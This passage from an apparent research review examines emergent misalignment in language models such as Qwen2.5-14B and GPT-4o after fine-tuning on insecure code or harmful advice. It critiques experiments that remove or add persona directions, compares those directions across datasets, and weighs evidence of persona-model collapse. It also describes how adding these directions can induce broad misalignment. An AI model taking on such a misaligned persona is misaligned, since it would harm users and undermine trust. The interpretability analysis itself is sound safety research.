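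The choice of layers probably matters more. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction at every layer, misalignment fell to 3.1%, which suggests that much of the remaining misalignment came from layers they hadn't previously edited. However, this edit also made responses less coherent, and they calculate misalignment as the share of all responses that are both coherent and misaligned, so a model that wrote only nonsense would score 0%. Removing a random direction at every layer, with the same loss of coherence, would show how much of the fall is due to incoherence.

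The objection to setting a component to zero also applies here. Suppose the component averaged −3 before the harmful training and +5 after it. Setting it to zero removes 5 of the 8 units that training added and leaves 3. About half the misalignment could therefore remain even if misalignment had only one dimension. Restoring the component's original average would test this.

Some evidence suggests a more complicated structure. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only a low-rank part of the weight changes from medical training, broad misalignment was weaker, and it strengthened steadily as they increased the rank. But the weight changes also contain what the model learned about giving medical advice, so we can't infer from their rank how many directions the persona occupies in the activations.

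The four-direction result doesn't settle the question either, because the directions came from prompts given to the original model rather than from the fine-tuned model's misaligned responses, and the edits covered only three layers. A better test would remove Drake and Eberstadt's direction, compare the remaining misaligned responses with aligned ones to find a second direction, and then remove both. The second direction would count as evidence of another dimension if removing it reduced misalignment more than removing a random one, with the original averages restored each time.

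Adding the persona directions to a model can be enough to cause misalignment, even if removing them leaves some misalignment behind. When the persona subspace was added to the original Qwen2.5-14B with increasing strength, broad misalignment rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment.

### Directions from different training data

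The failure of the insecure-code direction raises the question of whether different harmful datasets produce the same persona. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from models trained separately on insecure code, medical advice, financial advice and sports advice. After whitening the activations, a rescaling that LEACE also uses, they found a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the code and medical directions, and of 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs. They conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has its own direction.

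Whitening reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Li and colleagues, whose method resembles an ordinary difference in means, found a similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions in Olmo, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Format explains part of this difference. When they rewrote the medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, the resulting direction in Qwen had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original medical direction.

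Directions extracted from prompts suggest more overlap between domains. In the original Qwen2.5-14B, the persona subspaces for four domains, including code, shared on average 51% of their squared length, compared with less than 0.1% for random subspaces. But subspaces for writing style, estimated in the same way, shared 80%. A contrast that describes the same kind of speaker in every domain will naturally produce similar directions, so a large overlap doesn't show that separate harmful fine-tunes would use the same directions.

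Given these differences, removing one dataset's direction may not help a model trained on another. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.27, projecting out one leaves about 96% of the other's length. Li and colleagues' edit also raised misalignment in the medical model from 4.48% to 15.28%, which is harder to explain. This model's activations may have had a negative component along the insecure-code direction, in which case setting it to zero would have pushed the model towards the kind of misalignment that insecure code produces. Measuring the average component along that direction, and removing a random direction as a control, would help to test this.

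### The shape of persona space after training

Besides moving the Assistant, fine-tuning may change how a model represents other characters. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training causes persona-model collapse, in which the model loses its ability to distinguish characters and play them consistently. This can happen while the Assistant also shifts towards a darker character.

In one study, models answered 30 questions about moral values on a six-point scale while playing each of 100 personas. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one end of the scale in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. Across four models, a measure of how consistently each persona answered the same question also fell, by 75% on average after training on insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of this loss can occur without harmful data.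 None of the four showed a statistically detectable loss of MMLU accuracy after training on insecure code.

In Qwen3-235B, they then compared the participation ratio, which measures how evenly the variation among personas is spread over directions. At the final layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 3.5% lower after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two trained models differed by only about half a percentage point. Each kind of training was run only once, and both runs badly damaged the model's open-ended answers, whose coherence fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after insecure code and 45.6 after secure code. The secure-code model controls for some of this damage, but a less damaged pair would give clearer evidence of collapse.

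Other researchers mapped 48 to 200 roles in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found the opposite change. The participation ratio rose in every fine-tuned model, including controls that hadn't become misaligned. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Costa and Vicente recorded activations at the end of a persona prompt, before the model answered, and found their clearest effect at the last layer. The other researchers averaged activations over the responses the model wrote in each role, and made their main comparisons at a layer about 70% of the way through the model.

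In these maps, most of the change was a shift of all the roles in roughly the same direction. The shift also appeared in the controls, so it isn't specific to misalignment. Within each family, though, misalignment was higher in models where the Assistant had moved further than the other roles from its usual end of the Assistant Axis. With only three to five fine-tuned models per family, this evidence is suggestive at best.

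Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama, where the shift didn't point in the same direction as the difference between misaligned and aligned responses. So the largest change that fine-tuning makes to persona space isn't necessarily the one that causes the harmful behaviour.
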